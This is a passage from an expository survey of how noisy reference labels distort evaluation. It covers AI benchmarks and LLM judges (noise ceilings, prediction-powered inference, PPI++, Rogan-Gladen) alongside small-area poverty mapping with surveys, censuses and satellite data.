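The score is too low when m is below one half and too high when m is above it. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) uses a similar condition for medical tests. A new test has a "tendency to wrongly agree" if, when the reference test misdiagnoses a patient, the new test is at least as likely to repeat the mistake as to get the diagnosis right. If an evaluator can show that a model has this tendency with respect to its key, the measured score is an upper limit on the model's true accuracy.

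Medical researchers take the problem seriously because it can make a mediocre test look excellent. In a constructed example from *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, the reference test detects 50% of typhoid cases and the new test detects 80%. The new test's measured sensitivity is correct, at 80%, if the two tests miss cases independently, but it rises to 96% if their results among patients with typhoid have a correlation of 0.4.

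AI models can share an answer key's errors because they trained on its labels or have the same misconceptions as whoever wrote it. Difficulty alone can also make their errors overlap. If some yes/no questions mislead both the key's author and the model, the two will agree on wrong answers more often than they would if their errors were independent.

Land and Bikel found one reward model that matched 78% of flagged faulty labels, compared with 38% for its peers. On a benchmark with 5% wrong labels, that 40-point difference would give the model a two-point advantage on the leaderboard. If every item had two options, the faulty labels would raise that model's score and lower its peers' scores. However, the method flags labels that strong models reject, so the peers probably match more than 38% of all wrong labels. Land and Bikel found no similar anomaly among reward models on factual multiple-choice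 questions.

### Repeated annotation in AI evaluation

AI researchers have begun to use repeated ratings in this way, mostly to calculate the best score that a perfect model could get. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, does this for data sets in which people rate things such as the sound quality of a recording. The spread of ratings for each item shows how noisy its average rating is. Subtracting this noise from the total variance of the average ratings leaves the variance that a perfect model could explain:

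ceiling = √(1 − average noise variance / total variance)

Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with at least three ratings each. Unlike some older reliability measures, this one allows the number of ratings and the amount of disagreement to vary between items.

On 2,500 speech clips with five ratings each, a model that predicts sound quality had a correlation of 0.873 with the average ratings, where noise in the ratings set a ceiling of 0.954. Dividing the correlation by the ceiling suggests a correlation of about 0.92 with noise-free ratings. On clips with bursts of distortion, the correlation was only 0.392 and the ceiling 0.701. Noisy ratings partly explain the low score, but the corrected correlation would still be only 0.56, so the model also predicted the quality of these clips poorly.

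To test the method, Cumlin split the raters in each of four data sets into two groups and compared the squared ceiling from one group with the actual correlation between the groups. The figures were close in three data sets (0.798 and 0.801 in one) and less so in the fourth (0.258 and 0.297). This supports the arithmetic, but the test can't detect a bias shared by all the raters, because both groups came from the same pool.

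*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) shows how much an AI judge's measured agreement can depend on who the human raters are. Three experts, five crowdworkers and an AI judge rated each of 1,600 summaries of news articles. For coherence, the judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.57 with the experts' average and 0.03 with the crowdworkers', even though the crowdworkers' average was slightly more reliable (0.83, compared with 0.79 for the experts). Correcting for noise would raise the first correlation to 0.64 and leave the second at 0.03.

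The crowdworkers therefore agreed with one another, but on something that had little to do with what the experts or the judge were rating. Their scores did not distinguish between the 16 systems that wrote the summaries, so they are a poor reference for ranking the systems. This does not prove the experts right. The experts could see one another's first-round scores before giving their final ratings, so their errors were probably not independent, and their reliability may be overstated.

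The correction also fails when reliability is very low, because the reliability estimate is then too imprecise. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of AI judges that rate work from different occupations, estimates the reliability of its human averages for each occupation at only 0.09. Even a perfect judge could then reach a correlation of only about 0.30 with those averages. But the interval around the estimate implies a ceiling between 0.14 and 0.40, so a judge with a correlation of 0.14 might be perfect or mediocre. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports that one version of the correction, applied to a peer-review task, gave impossible correlations above 1 in 42% of resamples, so the corrected figure for that task means little.

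Automated essay grading has a related problem, because two teachers may give the same essay different marks. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) uses PRMSE, a measure that compares the AI's marks with an estimate of each student's true score instead of with one teacher's mark. The paper then compares the AI's PRMSE with a second human marker's. Because PRMSE is based on squared errors, it also penalises an AI that is consistently too generous.

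A second AI labeller is cheaper than a second group of people, but its errors are less likely to be independent of those in the original labels. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) describes a model called Laya whose training and test labels came from the same AI generator. A model can score higher on such a test by learning the generator's mistakes. As a check, an AI from a different family relabelled the 1,065 test items and agreed with the original labels on 96.5% of them.

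Laya's answers differed from the original label on 40% of the 37 disputed items and on 12% of the others. Only about 15 of its 140 errors were on disputed items, so faulty labels that a second AI can find do not explain most of its errors. Laya matched the original label on the other 60% of disputed items, either because those labels were right or because it had learned the same mistakes. The check could not find labels that both labellers got wrong in the same way.

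Agreement between AI judges is hard to interpret for the same reason. *RoPoLL* (2026) compared 13 judges on three data sets. The average correlation between two judges was 0.49 on the two data sets with human reference labels and 0.71 on the third, which had labels from GPT-4. The paper attributes the higher figure to judges having trained on similar grading standards. An evaluator who used two of these judges as G₁ and G₂ would take the 0.71 as a sign of reliable labels and make only a small correction, even if much of the agreement came from shared biases.

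*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the assumption of independence because language models share training text, synthetic data and alignment methods. Without that assumption, the models' answers alone give only a range for how often something is true. To narrow the range, an evaluator needs outside evidence of how often the models' labels are right.

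## Choosing between models when the truth is uncertain

Survey errors matter less when an evaluator only wants to know which of two maps is better and scores both against the same survey. If the survey's errors are unrelated to either map's errors, they add the same amount to both maps' average squared error. The better map therefore scores better on average, though it can easily score worse in a single test.

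Suppose that one map's poverty rates are typically 5 percentage points off and another's are 6 points off, while the survey figures are 10 points off. The maps' typical errors become 11.2 and 11.7 points when measured against the survey. If all the errors are independent and follow bell curves, the worse map will appear more accurate in about a third of tests with 50 areas, compared with about a tenth if the maps were tested against the true rates.

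A more serious problem arises when the survey figures used to score an estimate were also used to make it. This happens often in poverty mapping because the standard methods combine survey figures with a model's predictions.

### Weighting a thin survey against a prediction

A *direct estimate* is an area's poverty rate computed only from the households surveyed in that area. *Small Area Estimation with Geospatial Data* (Merfeld, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a primer for the United Nations Statistical Commission, uses Malawi's 2019 survey to show that direct estimates can be unreliable or unavailable for small areas. The survey gives reliable figures for the country's 32 districts, but not for its 420 Traditional Authorities, the next level down. It missed 121 of these, and the median sample in the others was 32 households. If half of the people in an area with that sample size are poor, the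 direct estimate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, or more if neighbours tend to have similar living standards.

*Small-area estimation* combines a thin survey like this with wider data, such as a census, to produce figures for small places. According to *Small Area Estimation for Poverty Mapping*, a chapter of the World Bank's guidelines on the subject, the most popular method that needs only area-level data is the one Fay and Herriot published in 1979 to estimate incomes in small parts of the United States. It has three steps:

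1. The statistician regresses the direct estimates on characteristics known for every area, such as average schooling. The regression gives each area a predicted poverty rate.
2. The gaps between direct estimates and predictions contain both survey error and model error. Subtracting the survey's error variance from the variance of the gaps leaves the model's error variance.
3. Each area's final estimate is a weighted average of its direct estimate and its prediction.

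The weights depend on the two variances:

estimate = w × direct estimate + (1 − w) × prediction, where w = σₘ² / (σₘ² + σₑ²)

Here σₑ is the standard error of the direct estimate and σₘ is the typical error of the model. Suppose an area's direct estimate is 40% with a standard error of 10 points, and the model predicts 25% with a typical error of 5 points. The weight on the direct estimate is 25/(25 + 100) = 0.2, so the final estimate is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 25 = 28%. If a larger survey reduced the standard error to 5 points, the weight would be 0.5 and the final estimate 32.5%. An area without any surveyed households has no direct estimate, so its final estimate is the model's prediction.

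If the survey and model errors are independent, the combined estimate is typically 4.5 points from the truth, closer than either of its ingredients. But an evaluator who used the direct estimates as the yardstick would reach the opposite conclusion about the survey:

| Method | Typical distance from the direct estimate | Typical distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate alone | 0 points | 10 points |
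| Fay-Herriot estimate | 8.9 points | 4.5 points |
| Prediction alone | 11.2 points | 5 points |

The least accurate method gets a perfect score because the evaluator is comparing the survey with itself. A flexible machine-learning model can also score too well if it memorises the survey's random errors during training and the evaluator then tests it on the same areas.

Holding some areas back avoids this, but Merfeld, Chen and colleagues point out that a held-out area has no direct survey estimate to combine with the prediction. The test therefore measures the method's accuracy in places the survey missed, and will probably understate its accuracy in places the survey reached.

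### Simulating every household in the census

Where a recent census exists, statisticians can work with households instead of area averages. The method of Elbers, Lanjouw and Lanjouw (2003) was the World Bank's default for more than fifteen years. It uses the survey to model how consumption depends on things the census also records, such as household size and education. It then simulates consumption for every household in the census many times, adding random variation each time, and counts the households that fall below the poverty line.

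*Empirical best prediction*, which Molina and Rao proposed in 2010, makes better use of the survey. If the surveyed households in a district are poorer than their characteristics would suggest, the method lowers its welfare estimates for the district's other households too. As in the Fay-Herriot formula, the size of the adjustment depends on how much survey data the district has.

Both methods simulate the whole distribution of consumption because a poverty rate depends on its spread as well as its average. This is a problem for *unit-context models*, which are meant to work without household data from the census. They predict each household's consumption from area averages alone, so they explain little of the variation between neighbours. *Poverty Mapping in Off-Census Years*, another chapter of the World Bank guidelines, reports simulations in which one such model overestimated poverty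 in every area when the poverty line was low and underestimated it in every area when the line was high. A statistician with real data would not know the direction of the error.

### A Mexican survey used as a census

No one knows the true poverty rate of a real municipality, so *Poverty mapping in the age of machine learning* (Corral, Henderson and Segovia, 2025) uses an artificial census, or *pseudo-census*, in which every municipality's rate is known exactly. *A Map of the Poor or a Poor Map?* (Corral, Himelein and colleagues, 2021) had created it from the very large 2015 Mexican survey mentioned earlier, which recorded incomes and was designed to represent each municipality. The pseudo-census contains about 3.9 million households in 1,865 municipalities, roughly three-quarters of all those in Mexico.

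The experiment then imitated what a mapmaker does:

1. The team drew 500 separate samples from the pseudo-census. The sampling procedure resembled that of an LSMS survey.
2. From each sample, they estimated municipal poverty with several methods.
3. They compared the estimates with the known rates and calculated each method's bias and mean squared error in every municipality.

Repeating the survey 500 times shows how much of a method's error is bias and how much is variance. A method that puts a municipality 6 points too high in every sample has a bias of 6 points, while one that is 6 points too high in half of the samples and 6 points too low in the rest has no bias. Both have a mean squared error of 36, but only the second would improve with a larger survey. A mapmaker with one real survey has only one estimate for each municipality, so they cannot tell these cases apart.

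The machine-learning method was *gradient boosting*, which builds a prediction from many small models, each fitted to the errors left by the ones before. The World Bank's *Can machine learning help us create a better poverty map?*, the team's summary, describes three versions. One used municipal averages from the census, another used public geographic data such as satellite measurements, and the third used both. The team compared them with the household-level methods and area-level models.

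Gradient boosting on census averages rivalled the older methods, even though those methods needed records for individual census households. The version with public geographic data, which was the closest of the three to the satellite maps that other researchers had been publishing, did poorly. Corral Rodas, Henderson and Segovia Juarez (2023) add in their working paper that this version did no better than traditional methods in simulations of who would receive aid.

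The experiment also tested the usual way of checking maps, which is to compare their predictions with direct estimates. Corral, Henderson and Segovia found that this check was misleading about which method was best, so a mapmaker who relied on it could have published a worse map. The researchers give two reasons. Direct estimates for small places are noisy, so a map's agreement with them can differ greatly from its agreement with the true rates. The usual measures of agreement, correlation and R², also do not show whether a map's estimates are too high or too low everywhere.

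This is strong evidence against choosing a map by its fit to a thin survey, but weaker evidence against using satellite data. In its version of the experiment, *Poverty Mapping in Off-Census Years* took the census averages from the same pseudo-census as the true poverty rates, so they were up to date. A real census might be ten years old, which would make the census-based methods less accurate but not those that use recent satellite data. The chapter also cautions that results from Mexico may not hold elsewhere.

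The pseudo-census also contains every mistake households made when reporting their incomes. Researchers can use it to measure how well a method recovers what a complete survey would have recorded, but not how far that record would have been from actual living standards.

### Why R² can miss a constant bias

Two different calculations are called R². The formula given earlier compares each prediction with the recorded value, so it penalises a map that is too high everywhere. But many researchers report the squared correlation, or the equivalent R² from a regression of the survey figures on the predictions.

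Suppose four districts have true poverty rates of 20, 30, 40 and 50%, and a map shows 35, 45, 55 and 65%. The map is 15 points too high in every district, but its squared correlation with the truth is exactly 1. The squared errors add up to 900, and the squared deviations of the true rates from their average add up to 500, so the other formula gives 1 − 900/500 = −0.8. By that measure, the map is worse than giving every district the national average.

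The correlation doesn't reveal the problem because it measures fit after a regression has fitted an intercept and slope. Here the fitted intercept would be −15, which would correct the map before it is scored. The fitted slope would also undo any uniform shrinkage. A government that only wants to rank districts may not mind, but one that needs to count the poor would greatly overestimate their number.

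Surveys can reveal this kind of bias at a higher level, where they are more precise. Merfeld, Chen and colleagues recommend averaging a map's estimates over each region and comparing the result with the region's direct estimate:

Z = (map average − direct estimate) / √(error variance of the map average + variance of the direct estimate)

A Z beyond about 2 in either direction would be unlikely if the map and the survey differed only by chance. If the regional survey figure has a standard error of 2 points and the map average has a standard error of 1 point, a 15-point difference gives a Z of 6.7. The comparison should cover only areas the survey reached and weight them the same way for the map and the survey. Even then, the error may be in the survey, for example if interviewers could not enter a conflict zone.

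Some statistics offices go further and multiply all the estimates in a region by a constant so that their average matches the survey, which is called *benchmarking*. In the example, the true average is 35% and the map's is 50%, so the multiplier is 0.7 and the corrected rates are 24.5, 31.5, 38.5 and 45.5%. The average is now right, but the gap between the poorest and richest districts has shrunk from 30 points to 21. Subtracting 15 points from each estimate would have given the correct rates, but the regional average alone is not enough to tell whether the map is off by a fixed number of points or by a fixed multiple. The World Bank guidelines advise against benchmarking where possible, while Merfeld, Chen and colleagues consider it a reasonable option in some settings.

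### The case for geospatial maps

Other economists, several of them also at the World Bank, are more positive about satellite data. Merfeld, Chen and colleagues conclude that adding it to a survey typically improves precision as much as making the survey three to seven times larger. A direct estimate with a standard error of 10 points would improve to somewhere between 4 and 6 points. Newhouse (2023), in a conference presentation, compares correlations with census-based estimates in four countries:

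| Country | Survey alone | Survey with geospatial data |
|---|---|---|
| Burkina Faso | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Mexico | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Sri Lanka | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Tanzania | 0.77 | 0.88 |

Correlations can hide a constant bias, so these figures mainly show that the combined estimates rank places better.

The largest of these tests resembles the Mexican experiment but uses real censuses. Merfeld, Dang and Newhouse (2025), in *Improving Estimates of Mean Welfare and Uncertainty in Developing Countries*, drew 100 samples from census data in each of seven African and Asian countries. They combined each sample with public geospatial data to estimate average household wealth in small areas, and compared four methods:

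| Method | Correlation with census | Mean squared error | Areas whose 95% interval contained the census value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical best prediction | 0.829 | 0.135 | 78% |
| Cubist regression | 0.868 | 0.110 | 84% |
| Extreme gradient boosting | 0.885 | 0.096 | 87% |
| Boosted regression forest | 0.822 | 0.159 | 89% |

Gradient boosting was the most accurate on average. For all four methods, the 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time, so they were too narrow. The boosted forest came closest to 95%, but only because its intervals were much wider.

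These results mostly concern assets, which earlier maps also predicted better than consumption. Merfeld, Dang and Newhouse tested poverty rates only in Malawi and Tanzania. Neither census measured consumption, so they predicted it from assets, which means the "true" poverty rates were also estimates. Merfeld, Chen and colleagues warn that such a benchmark can favour whichever method most resembles the model that produced it. For example, a linear model may do well against rates predicted by another linear model.

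The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they compare satellite data with different alternatives. Newhouse and his co-authors mostly ask whether a survey with satellite data is better than the survey alone, while Corral, Henderson and Segovia ask whether satellite data can replace a census. The answers can differ, as in the Mexican comparison described earlier, where satellite data improved on the survey but did not match the five-year-old census. Both sides accept that a recent, good census is preferable.

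The two sides also used satellite data at different geographic levels. The geographic version of the Mexican experiment used one set of averages per municipality. Merfeld, Chen and colleagues recommend matching households to data for their own village or grid cell, because averaging over a municipality discards much of the information. For example, a municipality with one rich town and many poor villages can have the same average night-time brightness as one where everyone is moderately poor.

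Many countries lack a recent census. *Small area estimation of poverty in four West African countries* (Edochie 2024) notes that three of the four had last held one between 2009 and 2014. In Mali, the survey reached fewer than 40% of the areas that needed estimates. Estimates for the other areas have to rely on predictions alone, and all the methods are weakest there. In the seven-country test, the 95% intervals from gradient boosting contained the census value in 92% of the areas that the survey had reached, but in only 83% of the others. Surveys are more likely to visit populous villages, so a model has less training data from remote ones.

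A model can have a good average score and still make large errors in particular places. Merfeld, Chen and colleagues cite a study of Malawi by van der Weide and others in which satellite-based estimates correlated well with census-based ones overall but differed considerably in some areas.

The dispute over unit-context models shows how a technical choice can decide a comparison. Corral, Himelein and colleagues blamed the models' bias on the missing household data. Merfeld, Chen and colleagues suspect the software's treatment of *survey weights*, which compensate for some households being more likely to be chosen than others. The software used the weights to estimate the average relationship but not to estimate how much households vary, and poverty rates depend on both. Other studies with different weighting found little bias in areas the survey had reached. The question is still open because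 the original test did not report results for surveyed and unsurveyed areas separately.

*Evaluating Alternative Approaches to Small Area Estimation of Poverty* (Dang, Do and colleagues, 2026) tested many methods on five rounds of Mexican and Brazilian census data. No method was always best. Methods that used data on households or villages were usually more accurate than those that used only area averages, but they differed little from one another. Models without household characteristics performed better when the census was old or the survey's answers contained random errors. Fay-Herriot estimates got worse when the samples were small or unrepresentative.

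In Mexico, applying survey weights without rescaling them made the linear models much less accurate and distorted the comparison between methods. An evaluator could easily have blamed the models instead of the weighting mistake. Comparing the methods under several plausible conditions, including an outdated census and an unrepresentative sample, is therefore more informative than looking for an overall winner.

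### Comparing AI models and judges on re-labelled items

The nearest AI equivalent of the pseudo-census is a benchmark in which experts have rechecked every item. Evaluators can then check whether they would have chosen the right model using the old labels. They more or less would have on FrontierMath but not on GSM8K, even though a far larger share of FrontierMath's problems was faulty. The error rate was therefore a poor guide to how reliable the ranking was.

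When experts can recheck only part of a benchmark, a random subset gives the fairest comparison of models. OpenAI's reviewers concentrated on SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. This was an efficient way to find broken tests, but repairing only those tasks would mostly help o3. Tasks that o3 passed but another model failed because of a faulty test would remain uncorrected.

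Experts can determine which of two judges is more accurate without checking every answer. If both judges mark each answer right or wrong, their accuracy can differ only on the answers where they disagree, and exactly one of them is correct on each of those. In the study of Olympiad problems by Ballon and colleagues, the mathematicians nearly always sided with GPT-5 mini over Omni-Judge when the problem and answer key were sound. The judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers to about 4,200 problems, which implies that GPT-5 mini was 6 or 7 percentage points more accurate on GPT-5's answers.

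### Pooling thin category scores

Evaluators often want a separate score for each subject or type of risk, and then face the same shortage of data as a statistician with 32 households per area. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) applies small-area estimation to this problem. For each topic, it takes a weighted average of a language model's score on that topic and a prediction based on the model's scores on other topics. As in the Fay-Herriot formula, the prediction gets more weight when a topic has few questions. The combined scores were more accurate than either the topic's own score or the prediction alone.

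A safety category can contain very few responses. Messing's analysis of AILuminate used 141 responses, and the benchmark covers 12 hazards, so an even split would give about 12 per hazard. The judges marked 6% of all responses unsafe. With 12 responses and a true rate of 6%, the standard error is about 7 points. If the true rates for different hazards typically lie 4 points from the average, a hazard's own score gets a weight of 16/(16 + 47), or about 0.25, and the overall average gets the rest. The estimated rate for a hazard with three unsafe responses out of 12 would then fall from 25% to about 11%, and the rate for a hazard with none would rise from zero to 4.5%.

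The standard error in this calculation has to come from the overall rate. Otherwise, a category with no unsafe responses would appear to have a standard error of zero, and the formula would give its score full weight. Twelve safe responses are weak evidence, since a model that fails 10% of the time would still produce 12 in a row more than a quarter of the time.

Pooling reduces the average error across categories, but it can understate the failure rate in the category that matters most. If a model's true rate of unsafe answers about one hazard is 25%, a pooled estimate of 11% understates it by more than half. The formula assumes that such extreme categories are rare, and a dozen responses per category provide little evidence against that assumption. An evaluator who sees three failures in 12 should therefore publish the raw count beside the pooled rate and test more prompts in that category.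 With 200 responses, the standard error falls to between 2 and 3 percentage points, and the pooled estimate depends mostly on the category's own score.

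## Correcting averages and effects with a few trusted labels

Pooling reduces the random error in small samples, but it cannot remove an error that is present in every category of a map's or a judge's predictions. To correct that error, an evaluator needs trusted labels for some of the cases. A few hundred or a few thousand labels can be enough to estimate how the predictions go wrong, and then to correct an average or an effect calculated from the predictions for all the other cases.

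### How far uncorrected predictions mislead

Proctor and colleagues measured the error that satellite predictions introduce into estimated slopes, using data on 40,000 one-kilometre grid cells in the United States. For six variables, including income, population density and forest cover, they had both a satellite prediction and a more accurate reference value. They added temperature and rainfall records and estimated the slope between pairs of variables, first with reference values for both and then with a satellite prediction in place of one. The reference data showed a clear relation in 40 of the 42 pairings.

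The median slope was off by 23% when the prediction was the explanatory variable and by 10% when it was the outcome. The 95% confidence intervals contained the reference slope less than a quarter of the time, partly because each regression used 28,000 cells, which made the intervals so narrow that even a modest bias put it outside them. The uncorrected slopes still had the right sign 99% of the time.

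Proctor and colleagues also reanalysed four papers. For two of them, better data covered the whole study, so the correct coefficient was known:

| Effect studied | Satellite data | After correction | Better data |
|---|---|---|---|
| US emissions programme on fine-particle pollution | −0.52 | −0.82 | −1.03 |
| Brazilian enforcement blacklist on deforestation | −0.50 | −0.42 | −0.40 |
| Electrification on wealth in Uganda | 0.23 | 0.41 | – |
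| Pollution on run-scoring in Indian cricket | 0.0041 | 0.0021 | – |

They summarise the uncorrected coefficients as ranging from 50% too low to 80% too high. The 50% matches the pollution study, but no row matches the 80%. The cricket coefficient is almost twice its corrected value, and the largest overstatement that better data confirm is 26%, in Brazil. The 80% may be how much the correction raised the Ugandan estimate.

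The Brazilian error arose because people responded to the measurement. The government's satellite system could not detect clearings smaller than 6.25 hectares. Landowners in blacklisted municipalities switched to smaller clearings, so the policy looked more effective than it was. A finer satellite map, used as the better data, detected many of these clearings.

### Multiple imputation

The corrected figures in the table come from *multiple imputation*, a method that statisticians developed for surveys with missing answers. It treats the true values as missing wherever there is only a prediction, and fills them in several times:

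1. In the trusted sample, regress the true value on the prediction and on every other variable in the planned analysis.
2. Draw a plausible set of coefficients from the range that this regression allows, since a small sample cannot determine them exactly.
3. Use these coefficients to fill in a value for every case without a trusted label, and add random noise as large as the regression's own errors.
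4. Run the planned analysis on the completed data as if all the values were real.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times and average the results.

The regression in step 1 has to include the other variables. Suppose a researcher wants to know how wealth affects school attendance. If the regression left out attendance, the filled-in wealth figures would be related to attendance only through the satellite prediction, and the estimated slope would be too small.

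The final uncertainty has two parts. With K completed data sets,

variance = W + (1 + 1/K) × B

where W is the average variance within each analysis and B is the variance of the estimates between analyses. If three completed data sets give slopes of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, each with a standard error of 0.3, the combined slope is 2.0 and its standard error is √(0.09 + 4/3 × 0.04) = 0.38. A researcher who filled in the data only once would report 0.3 and appear more certain than the evidence allows.

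Multiple imputation with 12,000 randomly chosen trusted cells cut the median error in the American data to 2% for both kinds of regression. The confidence intervals contained the reference slope more than 90% of the time, but about 6% of the estimates were still off by more than 25%.

The results were worse with fewer trusted labels. With 180 trusted cells, the median error was 13%. When the prediction was used as the outcome, correcting with fewer than about 500 cells gave worse results than not correcting. The error measure includes random as well as systematic error, so part of the increase is due to the noise of a small sample.

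The correction also made the estimates in the reanalyses less precise. In Brazil, it removed 83% of the bias but raised the standard error from 0.107 to 0.388. The corrected effect of −0.42 is close to the right answer, but a researcher with only this estimate could not have ruled out an effect of zero.

### Prediction-powered inference

To correct a simple average, an evaluator can do without an imputation model. *Prediction-powered inference* starts from an identity. For any set of cases, the average truth equals the average prediction minus the average error:

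mean(Y) = mean(Ŷ) − mean(Ŷ − Y)

Here Y is the true value and Ŷ is the prediction. The evaluator calculates the first term from all the cases and estimates the second from the trusted sample.

Suppose a judge flags 30% of a chatbot's 10,000 answers as wrong. Experts then check a random 500 of the 10,000. In this sample, the judge flags 31% and the experts find 22% wrong. False alarms make up 12% of the sample and misses 3%, so the judge's average error is 12 − 3 = 9 percentage points. Subtracting this from the judge's overall rate of 30% gives a corrected rate of 21%.

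The judge's error on each item is +1 for a false alarm, −1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.12 + 0.03 − 0.09² = 0.142. The standard error of the corrected rate is √(0.142/500), or about 1.7 points. The expert labels alone would give 22% with a standard error of √(0.22 × 0.78/500), or about 1.9 points.

The gain is small, because reaching the same precision without the judge would have taken about 605 expert labels. The judge's 10,000 verdicts therefore added as much precision as about 105 more expert labels. A worse judge can make the estimate less precise than the expert labels alone would. This happens whenever the judge's errors vary more than the true labels do, which is a particular risk when wrong answers are rare.

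A refinement known as PPI++ avoids this by deciding how much to trust the judge. The corrected rate can also be written as the experts' figure plus an adjustment, because 22% + (30% − 31%) is also 21%. The judge flagged slightly more answers in the trusted sample than overall, which suggests that the sample contains slightly too many wrong ones. PPI++ multiplies this adjustment by a weight t:

corrected rate = 22% + t × (30% − 31%)

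In the trusted sample, the experts judged 61% of the flagged answers wrong and 4% of the unflagged ones. Each additional flagged answer therefore means only about 0.57 more wrong answers on average, and the best weight is 0.57. With this weight, the corrected rate becomes 21.4% and its standard error falls to about 1.4 points. Using expert labels alone, it would take about 840 of them to reach the same precision.

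### The Rogan-Gladen correction

An older method works from the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It takes the formula for yes/no labels given earlier and solves it for the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the experts found 110 wrong answers among the 500. The judge had flagged 95 of them, a sensitivity of 86.4%, and had left 330 of the 390 right answers unflagged, a specificity of 84.6%. The corrected error rate is (0.300 + 0.846 − 1)/(0.864 + 0.846 − 1) = 20.6%.

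This is also the experts' figure plus a weighted adjustment. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows that the weight is 1/λ, where λ is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Here λ is 0.71, so the weight is 1.41. The methods therefore differ only in how strongly they react to the 1-point gap between the judge's two flagging rates:

| Method | Weight t | Corrected rate | Standard error |
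|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 0 | 22.0% | 1.9 points |
| PPI++ | 0.57 | 21.4% | 1.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1 | 21.0% | 1.7 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.41 | 20.6% | 2.3 points |

The Rogan-Gladen estimate is less precise than the expert labels alone, even though it uses 10,000 more verdicts. It can also give impossible results. If the judge had flagged only 10% of the answers, the formula would give a true rate of −8%.

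### When each correction is the better choice

The order in the table holds beyond this example. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that prediction-powered inference is always more precise than Rogan-Gladen in large samples if the trusted labels are drawn at random and the judge is better than chance but imperfect. For yes/no labels, PPI++ is as precise as any standard method can be. In their simulations with a judge that was right 60% of the time, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

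They also tried the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two AI responses. For three pairs of models, they kept 10% of the human votes as trusted labels and used GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 as the judge. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with plain prediction-powered inference and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen.

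Even in the best of these results, the judges agreed with people too rarely to reduce the number of human labels needed. Each pair had 414 to 494 votes, so the trusted samples contained only 41 to 49. By the usual formula, that many human votes alone give an interval about 23 to 26 points wide.

Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the Rogan-Gladen correction. Their formula implies that, even with unlimited judged answers, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both for the corrected score to be more precise than an estimate from the expert labels alone. At 90%, the true rate must also lie between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval.

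They recommend Rogan-Gladen anyway, because it still works when the true rate in the trusted sample differs from the true rate in the answers being scored. Suppose the evaluator in the example has 500 expert labels from a harder test, where half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, and reuses them to score ordinary questions, where 20% are wrong. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both, it flags about 51% of the answers on the hard test and 30% of the ordinary ones.

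Rogan-Gladen then gives the right answer, 20%. Prediction-powered inference gives about 29%, because false alarms and misses nearly cancelled out on the hard test but do not on the ordinary questions. PPI++ gives about 35%, because its smaller weight keeps the estimate closer to the misleading 50%.

The choice therefore depends on where the trusted labels come from. PPI++ is better if the evaluator can draw them at random from the answers being scored. If they come from elsewhere, Rogan-Gladen may be the only one of these methods that works, but it requires the judge's error rates to be the same on the labeled answers as on the answers being scored. That is doubtful in this example, since a judge may well make more mistakes on harder questions.

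### Correcting a comparison between models

For a comparison between two models, the Rogan-Gladen correction amounts to dividing the measured gap by λ. In the earlier example, where λ was 0.7, this corrects the measured gap of 14 points to 20. The correction works only if λ is the same for both models. Evaluators have an incentive to assume it is, because they can then label one model's answers and reuse the estimate of λ for every other model.

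*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tests this shortcut on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of its lead were:

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared labels | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
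| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels for each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the error much larger, because the judge's λ was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead, and its interval just missed the true value. The only interval that contained the true value was too wide to be useful.

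An evaluator can check for this problem by estimating λ separately for each model, but finding no clear difference does not make a shared correction safe. On the mathematics questions, the two models' values of λ were not clearly different, and Gemma was truly 0.3 points ahead. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ with separate labels put it 0.9 points behind, with an interval that included the true gap.

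### Training a model to make harmless errors

Prediction-powered inference can also correct an estimated effect. The researcher estimates the bias with the error regression described earlier and subtracts it from the effect estimated with the predictions. If the trusted sample is small, the estimate of the bias is imprecise, which makes the corrected effect more uncertain.

Gordon and colleagues therefore try to prevent the bias while training the prediction model. Their method, *adversarial debiasing*, comes from fairness research, where computer scientists used it to stop a model's predictions from depending on race or gender. It trains two models against each other. The main model predicts the outcome, such as forest cover, from satellite data. The second model, the adversary, uses the main model's errors to predict which places received the treatment. If it succeeds, the errors are related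 to the treatment, and training penalizes the main model.

In a simpler version, the main model minimises

average squared error + α × |covariance of the errors with the treatment|

The researcher chooses α by testing several values on held-out labels. If α is too small, the bias remains, and if it is too large, the model can keep the penalty low with predictions close to random.

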